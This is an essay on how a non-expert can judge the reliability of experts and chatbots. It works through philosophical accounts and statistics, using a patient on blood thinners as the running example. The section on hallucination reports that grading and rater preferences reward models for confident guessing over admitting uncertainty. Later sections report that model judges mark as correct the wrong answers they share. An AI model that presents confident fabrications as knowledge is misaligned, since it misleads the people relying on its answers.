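# How a novice can judge the reliability of expert and AI-generated answers

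## What a novice can check and what has to be taken on trust

People who do not know a field often have to decide whether to believe an answer from a source that may know it better. Philosophers call this the novice–expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Chatbots have added a new version, in which a machine's answer disagrees with a person's.

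Suppose a patient with no training in pharmacology is on a blood thinner and about to have a tooth out. Her doctor tells her to stop the tablets two days beforehand, but a chatbot's answer is to keep taking them. Stopping raises the risk of a clot and continuing raises the risk of bleeding, so she can't just pick the cautious option.

### Source, answer and author

She could ask whether the source is usually right about questions like hers, whether this particular answer is right, and who or what wrote it. The last may be unclear when a reply arrives through a clinic's messaging system, because a chatbot may have drafted it.

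Grundmann's chapter *Experts* points out that a real expert's judgement on a particular matter may owe more to bias or a vested interest than to expertise. Grundmann adds that renowned scientists sometimes take up crackpot theories late in their careers, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who came to dispute that a virus causes AIDS. So if a novice has good reason to trust a source, its answer is more likely to be right but could still be wrong.

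Several studies of medical chatbots tested whether people can tell a chatbot's answers from a human's. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, took ten exchanges between patients and their providers from health records and had ChatGPT answer the same questions, partly to find out whether patients can tell the two kinds of reply apart. Hulman, Dollerup and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT- versus human-generated answers to frequently asked questions about diabetes*, gave the staff of a Danish diabetes centre ten questions, each with two answers, and asked them to identify the answer ChatGPT had written.

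Recognising whether a chatbot or a doctor wrote an answer does not show whether the advice is sound. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of doctors with ChatGPT on real questions about medicines, beginner-level evaluators recognised 69 of 70 chatbot answers and experts recognised all 70. They may have needed little knowledge of pharmacology to do so, because the chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words and the doctors' 77. Two other investigators checked separately for factual errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals evaluated ten replies from GPT-3.5 and ten from doctors. They recognised 73% of the GPT replies and only 50% of the doctors' replies, and the two sets did not differ significantly in accuracy. With only twenty messages, the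 study could have missed a real difference. Taken at face value, though, the result means that even a perfect guess at the author would have told a reader nothing about accuracy. Knowing the author helps indirectly, when the reader already knows something about how often that author is right.

### Novices, experts and two kinds of evidence

A novice is someone who does not know a field well enough to check an answer in it directly. An expert in one field is a novice in most others, as a cardiologist is when she reads a building contract. Goldman adds that a novice may well have opinions about the field but is not confident enough in them to use them to choose between experts.

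"Expert" is harder to define. For Goldman, it means someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. An expert must know far more than most people and also meet an absolute standard. Grundmann illustrates the absolute standard with the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert at assessing personality from the shape of the skull because nobody can do that competently. Grundmann also thinks that a definition in terms of true beliefs counts too many people as experts. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but immediately gets the answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Nearly all of Max's mathematical beliefs are true, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore requires that an expert have more of the field's evidence than most people, reason from it better, and meet the absolute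 standard as a result. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, instead defines experts by their capacity to advance knowledge in the field, rejecting rival accounts that define them by what they can do for laypeople.

For someone who only wants an answer, this dispute matters less than it might seem. Max would serve her about as well as his friend would, as long as the friend answers the phone. Likewise, she needs to know how often a chatbot is right about questions like hers, not whether it counts as an expert.

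A novice can use two kinds of evidence to judge an answer. Direct evidence comes from the content of the answer, such as a faulty step in the argument. Indirect evidence consists of facts about the source, such as credentials, past accuracy, interests or agreement with others. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror cannot check the testimony against the event, but can learn that one witness was elsewhere that night or has poor eyesight.

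A novice can follow some direct evidence. Suppose the chatbot explains that a dentist can stitch a bleeding gum, while a clot in the brain is much harder to treat. The patient can follow that reason. She can also understand a claim about whether two days without tablets raises the risk of a clot enough to matter, but she cannot assess it. She may not understand a remark about her "INR", a laboratory measure of how slowly blood clots, at all. Goldman distinguishes these last two cases, but in both she cannot weigh the argument as a whole. Grundmann is more pessimistic. He holds that how convincing laypeople find an expert's claim does not correlate with whether it is true, and that true scientific theories often strike them as completely counterintuitive.

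*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) objects that philosophers since Goldman have mostly written as if all novices were alike and all competent within their limits. It places novices on a continuum. Near one end are people who judge accessible arguments and sources well. Some cannot weigh an argument, often because they had little schooling, but can still tell a trustworthy adviser from a poor one. Others reason well enough but misjudge the person, for instance out of political hostility. Many people who refuse vaccines, on this account, have trouble judging both the argument and the agency behind it. Novices can also be misled through no fault of their own. The tobacco industry spent heavily to persuade the public that scientists still disagreed about lung cancer, so a smoker who sensibly tried to follow the majority of experts could easily have misjudged what most of them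 believed.

### Base rates and the odds rule

A source's track record is the known rate at which it has correctly answered earlier questions of a particular kind. A novice can use it to estimate the base rate, the share of the source's answers to such questions that are right, before examining a new answer. The kind of question matters because a chatbot's score on general trivia is a poor guide to its accuracy on blood thinners.

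The patient then notices something about the answer itself. The likelihood ratio of such a sign is how much more often it appears with right answers than with wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that the sign tells her nothing. The rule for combining the two quantities is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80 of every 100 questions about medicines and dental work (all numbers here are invented). A patient asks it a question, asks again in a fresh conversation, and gets the same answer. If this happens with 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, then 72 of the 80 right answers and 9 of the 20 wrong ones come back unchanged. The probability that the patient's answer is right is therefore 72 out of 81, or about 89%. In terms of odds, the repeated answer has a likelihood ratio of 2 (90% divided by 45%), which raises the odds that it is right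 from 4:1 to 8:1.

If the answer had changed, the ratio would have been 10% divided by 55%, or about 0.18, and the probability would have dropped to 42%. She might then suspend judgement (accept neither answer because the evidence is too weak) and ring a pharmacist. Following the chatbot's answer would be overreliance if it was wrong and her own judgement or the doctor would have served her better.

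The novice's starting estimate affects the result as much as the sign does. If a source is right only half the time, the same repeated answer raises the probability that it is right to just 67%. If a confident tone accompanies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, hearing it should not change her estimate. She can multiply her starting odds by the ratios of several signs, but only if the signs are independent of one another among right answers and among wrong ones. Otherwise she counts the same evidence twice.

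### Calibration and discrimination

A reader's confidence in an answer can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

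Imagine three people who read the same ten answers, six right and four wrong.

| Reader | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% for all | 60% for all | Perfect | 0.5 |
| Omar | 99% for all | 90% for all | Poor | 1 |
| Ines | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | Perfect | 0.71 |

Ruth's row follows an example from Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. She correctly estimates that six of the ten answers are right but can't tell which six. Omar ranks every right answer above every wrong one, yet anyone who accepted every answer he rated above 85% would accept all four errors. Of the answers Ines rates at 80%, four in five are right, and of those she rates at 40%, two in five are right. Her AUC is calculated from the 24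 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She rates the right answer higher in 12 pairs, the wrong one higher in 2, and both the same in 10, which count half.

With an AUC like hers, screening out most errors also means rejecting many correct answers. Yona and colleagues report that language models' own confidence scores mostly have AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct answers. The lay readers Steyvers and colleagues tested did worse than the models, with an AUC of about 0.6.

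### How a language model gives a fluent wrong answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a vast collection of writing. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that came next. Developers then train the model further, using people's ratings and automatic scoring to steer it towards useful answers. To answer a question, the model produces one word or fragment, adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to produce the next.

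Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the model learns them very well, but many individual facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. Three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, each gave a plausible but wrong title for his dissertation. Their mathematical analysis links such errors to rarity. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though it should very seldom miss Einstein's. The patient's question may depend on facts that are common in the training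 text or on rare ones, and the patient cannot tell which from how the answer is written.

The model could in principle answer "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold and a penalty, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses nine points. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a confident fabrication.

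Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must make them on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise produced "I don't know" would never make one, though few people would want to use it. Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that frontier models without external tools still make confident mistakes on simple factual questions. They argued that most of the improvement so far has come from adding more facts to the models rather than from better separating what a model has learned from what it has not.

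A model thus produces wrong answers by the same process as right ones, in the same grammar and often in the same tone, so fluency is probably almost no help in telling them apart. Asking the question again is a better test, as the three birthdays suggest, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

### Four views on what the novice should do

Goldman and many later philosophers think a novice can use outside signs, such as credentials, past accuracy and the agreement of independent experts, to decide which of two conflicting experts to believe. Others think novices should rely on people and institutions that are held accountable for their mistakes. A third group would trust whichever source, human or machine, has the better measured record on similar questions. A fourth proposal is to make the sources argue, usually in a debate where two informed parties defend opposing answers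 and a less informed judge decides.

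## First view: outside signs show a novice which source to believe

The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Others, among them Tyler Burge, hold that people may accept what they hear unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that Burge's rule is no help to someone who hears two experts contradict each other, since she can't accept both. He asks what she could find out about the two, while remaining a novice, that would justify trusting one more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

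- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

Goldman had human experts in mind, but the patient on blood thinners could look for the same five signs in her doctor and in the chatbot whose answer contradicts his.

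### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and the novice may be able to check it. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so following it seldom helps her much.

Goldman thinks a novice who can't tell whether two experts' answers are sound can still learn something from how they argue. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never manages to answer hers, the novice can infer that the first expert probably knows more about the subject and so is more likely to be right. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they do in court.

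If the patient repeats the chatbot's point about clots to her doctor and he has an answer ready, that is mild evidence that he has thought about it before. A ready answer from the chatbot is weaker evidence. A language model can produce a rebuttal to almost any objection in seconds, so it is probably about as likely to have a reply when its first answer was wrong as when it was right. Mistakes on points the patient can check still count against either source. For example, she can see for herself if the chatbot misstates the dose printed on her packet.

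### Agreement, and voices that only repeat

From 1923 to 1993, American courts relied on agreement among experts. The governing test admitted scientific testimony only if the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. Goldman allows that a novice may be right to side with the majority when nearly all experts agree, but he denies that each additional expert who agrees always adds evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement gives the novice no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. Likewise, a rumour heard from four people is no more credible than one heard from a single person if all four passed it on uncritically.

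He backs this up with the odds rule. Suppose expert X endorses an answer, and then Y endorses it as well. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the likelihood ratio of the two endorsements together is:

[P(X endorses | right) ÷ P(X endorses | wrong)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, right) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses, wrong)]

The first bracket is what the novice learns from X alone. If Y is a blind follower, Y endorses whatever X endorses, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the bracket equals 1. The second bracket is also 1 if Y goes along with X 40% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y's agreement helps only if Y is more likely to go along with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

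Y might meet that condition by reaching the answer separately, for instance through an independent experiment, or by checking X's reasons and finding no flaws. Goldman thinks a novice can often expect scientists to check one another's reasons. But he says she shouldn't assume it, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. So when experts are split, a small group of reliable and independent thinkers can outweigh a larger one. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists.

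Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind this argument is true in general. He holds that Goldman's formal argument for the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the supporting examples are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of siding with the majority.

The principle can fail because followers choose whom to follow. Suppose a town has 100 doctors (all numbers here are invented). Fifty are good and answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the other fifty are poor and answer only 50% correctly. A patient who picks a doctor at random gets a right answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of the good doctors have a follower who repeats everything they tell him, but only 40% of the poor ones do, because followers compare doctors a little before choosing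 one. Then 60 doctors have a follower, and 46 of them, or 77%, will answer a given question correctly. The follower's agreement therefore raises the probability that the doctor is right from 70% to 77%, even though the follower knows nothing about the question.

This example is consistent with Goldman's formula, because a doctor who is right is now more likely to have a follower who agrees. But it contradicts the assumption that someone who merely copies can never add evidence. The follower adds none if he chose the doctor at random or if the patient already knows how good the doctor is. Nor does a second follower who joined only because he saw the first. Economists call a chain of such imitation an information cascade, and Coady uses their work to explain what he thinks is true in the principle.

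A second dentist's opinion is most useful to the patient if he has looked at her case and might have disagreed with the first dentist. If both are repeating the same guideline, the second opinion mainly confirms that the first dentist remembered it correctly.

### Do several chatbots count as several opinions?

The novice could also ask three chatbots from three companies. None of them simply repeats another's answers, but their developers trained them on much of the same public text, so they may all have picked up the same mistake.

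Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong options mislead people and models more than others do, and the comparison with random choice doesn't account for that. Even so, one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both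 missed.

Newer models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together). To show how much independent evidence a panel of n judges holds, Hossain and colleagues used this formula, where ρ is the average correlation:

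effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three leading models counted as about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ 2.12). Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21 and counted as about 3.5.

These figures also give a rough value for the second bracket in Goldman's formula. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, the second agrees with the first about 96% of the time when the first is right and about 60% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if the errors were independent. This makes the second model more informative than a blind follower, but much closer to one than to an independent model. The correlation could well be higher or lower when models answer a patient's question, which is a different task from comparing two responses.

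There is also good evidence that agreement between models can be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares several ways of choosing among one model's twelve attempts at a problem. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's most frequent answer was right 37% of the time. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies, each of which had answered the problem once, was right 57% of the time. Competition problems have many possible answers, so models that get one wrong usually give different answers, while those that get it right all give the same number.

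That advantage shrinks on other kinds of question. Liu counted how often the whole panel agreed on a single wrong answer. It never happened on 60 problems from two years of the competition, but it happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The panel's most common answer was right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so at least 24% of its unanimous answers on that test must have been wrong. Liu attributes the agreement on wrong answers to the test's ten-option format, which is odd because the science questions had only four options and should have produced more coincidences. Shared misconceptions seem at least as likely a cause. Agreement is even less informative for the patient's question, because she has only two options, stopping or continuing, and any two models that get it wrong will agree.

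Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures may reflect errors in the answer key or the marking. Failing together is also less dangerous to a novice than agreeing on a wrong answer, because she at least has a warning when the models' answers differ.

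Asking one chatbot repeatedly gives weaker evidence than the previous section's example assumed, at least on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from 2025. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. A steady answer from this model therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The ratio was about 1.9 for a smaller model told to reason step by step, close to the invented figure of 2 used for the patient's repeated question. In a small exploratory check, Ding also found that GPT and Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

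Human experts also share errors, but comparisons with AI models are scarce. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known and found an average error correlation of 0.77. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, but the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human range comes from other research and his measure of error pushes the correlation up. He measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so two forecasters who independently gave a 30% chance to something that then happened are both off by 0.7.

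Spiro also found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release closely matched the models' across five topics (a correlation of 0.87). He concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, but five topics are too few to establish that. If he is right, a chatbot that agrees with a doctor may partly be repeating what doctors have written.

A novice who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a source that is likely to make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open one, the average correlation between their errors fell to 0.07. But the small models were wrong far more often, and on one of the two datasets a mixed panel of eleven models scored 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. The patient would probably do better to ask a pharmacist who looks up her prescription than to ask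 another chatbot, because the pharmacist is well informed and works partly from different information.

### Appraisals and credentials

Goldman treats a degree or licence as a kind of agreement. The people who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the field that awards it. He cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health professions, which value credentials highly although Dawes found their expertise very much in doubt. Grundmann similarly argues that charlatans can have a good reputation without being competent, while unrecognised geniuses can lack one.

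The doctor's licence gives the patient some evidence that he knows how blood thinners work. It is weaker evidence that he keeps up with advice on dental extractions. Critics of this approach object that a novice would already need some expertise to know which qualifications are relevant to which questions.

A chatbot has no exact equivalent of a medical licence. The closest is a good score on a medical exam, but doctors also complete years of supervised work with patients, and examiners rely on that training to cover what the exam leaves out. Scores on standard tests are closer to a track record than to a credential. Developers also replace their models often, so an appraisal of last year's version may not apply to the one the novice is using.

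A novice might ask a second chatbot to appraise the first one's answer. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by using one model's answers to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often greatest for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Having a model appraise its own work did no better. On the 30 competition problems in Liu's study, a model that scored its own twelve attempts and picked the best was right 30% of the time, compared with 37% when it gave its most frequent answer.

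### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other more. Goldman adds that interests can also distort sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies might mainly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which could explain some of the difference. A novice still has reason to discount the industry's favourable reports, and she can often find out who paid for a study without understanding it.

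Biases that run through a whole field are harder for a novice to see. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders because their funding depends on it. Agreement among these researchers and the credentials they award each other would also mislead her.

With a chatbot, the interests that matter are the developer's. The developer probably gains nothing from whether this patient takes her tablets, but it wants people to like the product and keep using it. As the previous section described, human raters tend to prefer confident answers and most tests reward guessing. A novice should therefore expect the model to tend to sound sure whichever answer it gives, and knowing this doesn't tell her whether to stop or continue the tablets. The developer's interests matter more when she asks about its own products, its competitors or laws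 that would restrict it.

The doctor's interests may be more relevant here. If the gum bled, the patient would come straight back to complain about his advice, while a clot some weeks later might never be traced to two missed days of tablets. So the doctor has some reason to prefer stopping the tablets, even if he is sincere.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but it is unclear how a novice could use them. To know how often an expert was right, someone has to check the expert's past answers, and a novice by definition can't do that.

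His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today can only guess whether that is true, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can still see that it starts after the mechanic has finished.

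Luck is a poor explanation for some of these successes. A doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to find the right one repeatedly by guessing. Yes-or-no predictions are much easier to get right by chance. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only from that person will be impressed for no good reason.

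Goldman admits that novices can seldom look up the record they need. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. Goldman suggests that a few verified experts can vouch for many others, because people they have trained, or whose work they rate highly, probably share some of their skill.

In *Track Records*, Huang gives a reason to be careful with that suggestion. She simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tossed the coin once, updated their estimate with some random error, and received a score for how well they had predicted the toss. All the scientists could see one another's complete records. In one version, they formed their beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other, most of them also moved their estimates towards the average view of the colleagues with the best records.

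Following the best records made the community less accurate. Some scientists had good records in the early rounds by luck, and the others adopted their mistaken estimates. After that, everyone's estimates were so similar that further tosses did little to distinguish the better scientists from the worse. A scientist's standing among her colleagues also became a much weaker sign of accuracy, so a layperson would have less reason to trust whomever the experts admire. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round to listen to one another, and improved a little when half of them chose their informants at random.

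Everyone in this model gathers evidence as well as listening, so it contains no complete novice. The patient's choice of adviser also won't distort what doctors believe. Huang notes that a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn more slowly whom to consult, gives a much more hopeful result. As in Huang's model, though, an adviser's short record can be mostly luck, and other experts may respect the adviser because of that same lucky start.

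Track records and expertise also both depend on feedback. People improve at a judgement when they find out quickly and clearly whether they got it right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who coaches schoolteachers may never learn which advice helped, because so much else affects how a class performs. Years of experience may then increase the coach's confidence without improving their skill.

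Doctors get poor feedback on the advice to stop blood thinners. Suppose stopping for two days causes a clot in one patient in 500 (again an invented figure). A doctor who had given that advice to 200 patients would have a 67% chance of never having seen a clot result from it. His record would then look perfect to him and to any patient who asked around, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the advice was good. To judge that, he would have to rely on studies that followed thousands of people.

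Similarly, a chatbot's long run of correct answers in mathematics is weak evidence about its advice on medicines. Developers can mark a model's mathematics answers automatically and train it on the results, but they rarely find out whether a particular patient bled or had a clot after following its advice. Its answers on medicines may still be good if the relevant studies were in its training text, but the patient would need to see its record on similar questions to know.

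## Second view: novices should rely on accountable people and institutions

Goldman leaves the choice of source to the novice, but other philosophers doubt that she can choose well. They think she should rely on people and institutions that catch mistakes and hold someone responsible for them. On this view, the patient's best reason to follow her doctor is that a licensing board, his colleagues and the courts can all hold him accountable for bad advice.

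### Rational belief without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. There is too much of it, and much of it makes sense only after long training. He describes the layperson's position with a formula:

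B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p.

A layperson may be unable to repeat an expert's inquiry, judge it or even understand it. Hardwig thinks the layperson can still rationally believe the expert's claim, as long as they have good reasons to think that the expert carried out the inquiry.

Hardwig denies that B's reasons are evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A. The apparent conflict with the odds rule, under which B should become more confident in p on hearing that a reliable person believes it, is mostly about the word "evidence". B learns a good deal from the discovery, even though it adds nothing to what the experts know about p. Hardwig says that most of his conclusions need only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

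Hardwig also argues that thinking for oneself can be irrational. The patient may raise the chatbot's point about clots with her doctor, but only someone with his training can judge whether it is a good one. If the doctor dismisses it and she still finds it convincing, Hardwig thinks she should defer to the doctor. He makes an exception where she has reason to think the doctor is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, he says, because they can test a biased colleague's arguments and will detect the bias.

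Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig's main example is an experiment on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. The report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. None of the 99 could have revised the theory in light of the results, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) takes up Hardwig's cases and proposes a way trust can ground knowledge.

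The patient's doctor is in a similar position. He has probably never run a trial of blood thinners and relies on the people who have. When the patient trusts him, she is trusting a network of researchers, statisticians and guideline committees, and relying on him to pass on what they found.

Hardwig offers much less guidance when experts disagree. If even the best of them are divided, he says, the layperson must either suspend judgement or choose on a basis that is admittedly not rational. In a footnote about a patient who has received conflicting medical opinions, he calls her problem excruciating and insists only that she should not read up on her condition and then diagnose herself. Suspending judgement doesn't much help the patient on blood thinners either, because she still has to take tomorrow morning's tablet or skip it.

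### Juries and cognitive islands

Suppose mathematicians disagreed over whether Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a dozen people who were not mathematicians were asked to hear both sides and decide. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer thinks that American courts do something disturbingly close to this when a jury chooses between scientific witnesses. He argues that nobody can choose non-arbitrarily between competing scientists without understanding the aims and methods of science. Most judges and jurors lack that understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Their choice is therefore arbitrary even when it happens to be right, and the verdicts that depend on it are often unjustified in law. Brewer calls the principle these verdicts violate "intellectual due process".

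When the witnesses are sincere and about equally qualified, he expects a non-expert to do no better on average than a coin toss. He proposes giving such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

Brewer's argument is strongest in court, because lawyers on both sides look for witnesses with impressive credentials, so the jury learns little by comparing the two experts' credentials. Nobody matched the patient's doctor and her chatbot in this way, so outside signs may still help her judge between them.

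In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks more generally which fields a novice can judge from outside. In some fields, anyone can see whether the experts succeed. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says, but he can see that planes rarely crash, so he has reason to trust the field as a whole and, through it, the licences it gives its members. Novices can't check other fields this way, but they can check a field that is linked to them. Nguyen can't judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors and bombs work.

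A cognitive island is a field where only experts can recognise expertise, because it has no test that outsiders can interpret and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and he suspects that philosophy and macroeconomics might qualify too. He calls a field that is almost an island, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, a cognitive swamp.

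Some philosophers conclude that expert advice is useless in subjects where only experts can recognise experts, since anyone who can recognise one doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that people with some ability can still learn from those with more. If a student repeatedly comes to see his adviser's arguments as better than his own, he has good reason to think the adviser is more expert. A complete novice lacks the ability to start learning this way. Someone with poor judgement is worse off, because he will tend to choose advisers who share his errors and strengthen them. Institutions can't easily help him, since people with different moral views will never agree on who should license moral experts.

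### Levy's argument against outside signs

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, applies a similar worry to every sign on Goldman's list. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a lasting dispute, both sides display the signs. Each has fluent rebuttals, well-qualified supporters, claimed successes and complaints about the other side's motives.
2. To find out which side's signs are genuine, the novice must judge matters such as whether a consensus formed in a healthy way, whether a source of funding distorts research and whether a past success is relevant.
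3. Making those judgements reliably takes expertise.
4. Even genuine experts are unreliable when they settle questions outside their own field, and a novice is in no better position than they are.
5. So a novice who uses the signs to settle a lasting dispute is unreliable, and knowing that she reached her view in this way gives her a reason to doubt it.

Experts who settle questions outside their own fields commit what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Levy thinks Goldman's advice encourages novices to do much the same.

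Levy mainly argues that it takes expertise to read the signs of reliability. Goldman told novices to discount experts who merely copy one another, but he points out that scientists constantly have to depend on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and would doubt a hypothesis of her own that conflicted with it. The right amount of dependence probably differs between glaciology and computational linguistics, and an outsider can't tell when it has turned into groupthink, as climate contrarians claim it has among climate scientists.

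Novices also struggle to judge track records. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In harder cases, even experts can't agree on what happened. By one estimate, the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America. By another, it caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But other researchers have found that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If researchers can't settle how many people a recession killed, a layperson has little chance of working out which economist or epidemiologist was right about the harm done by COVID lockdowns.

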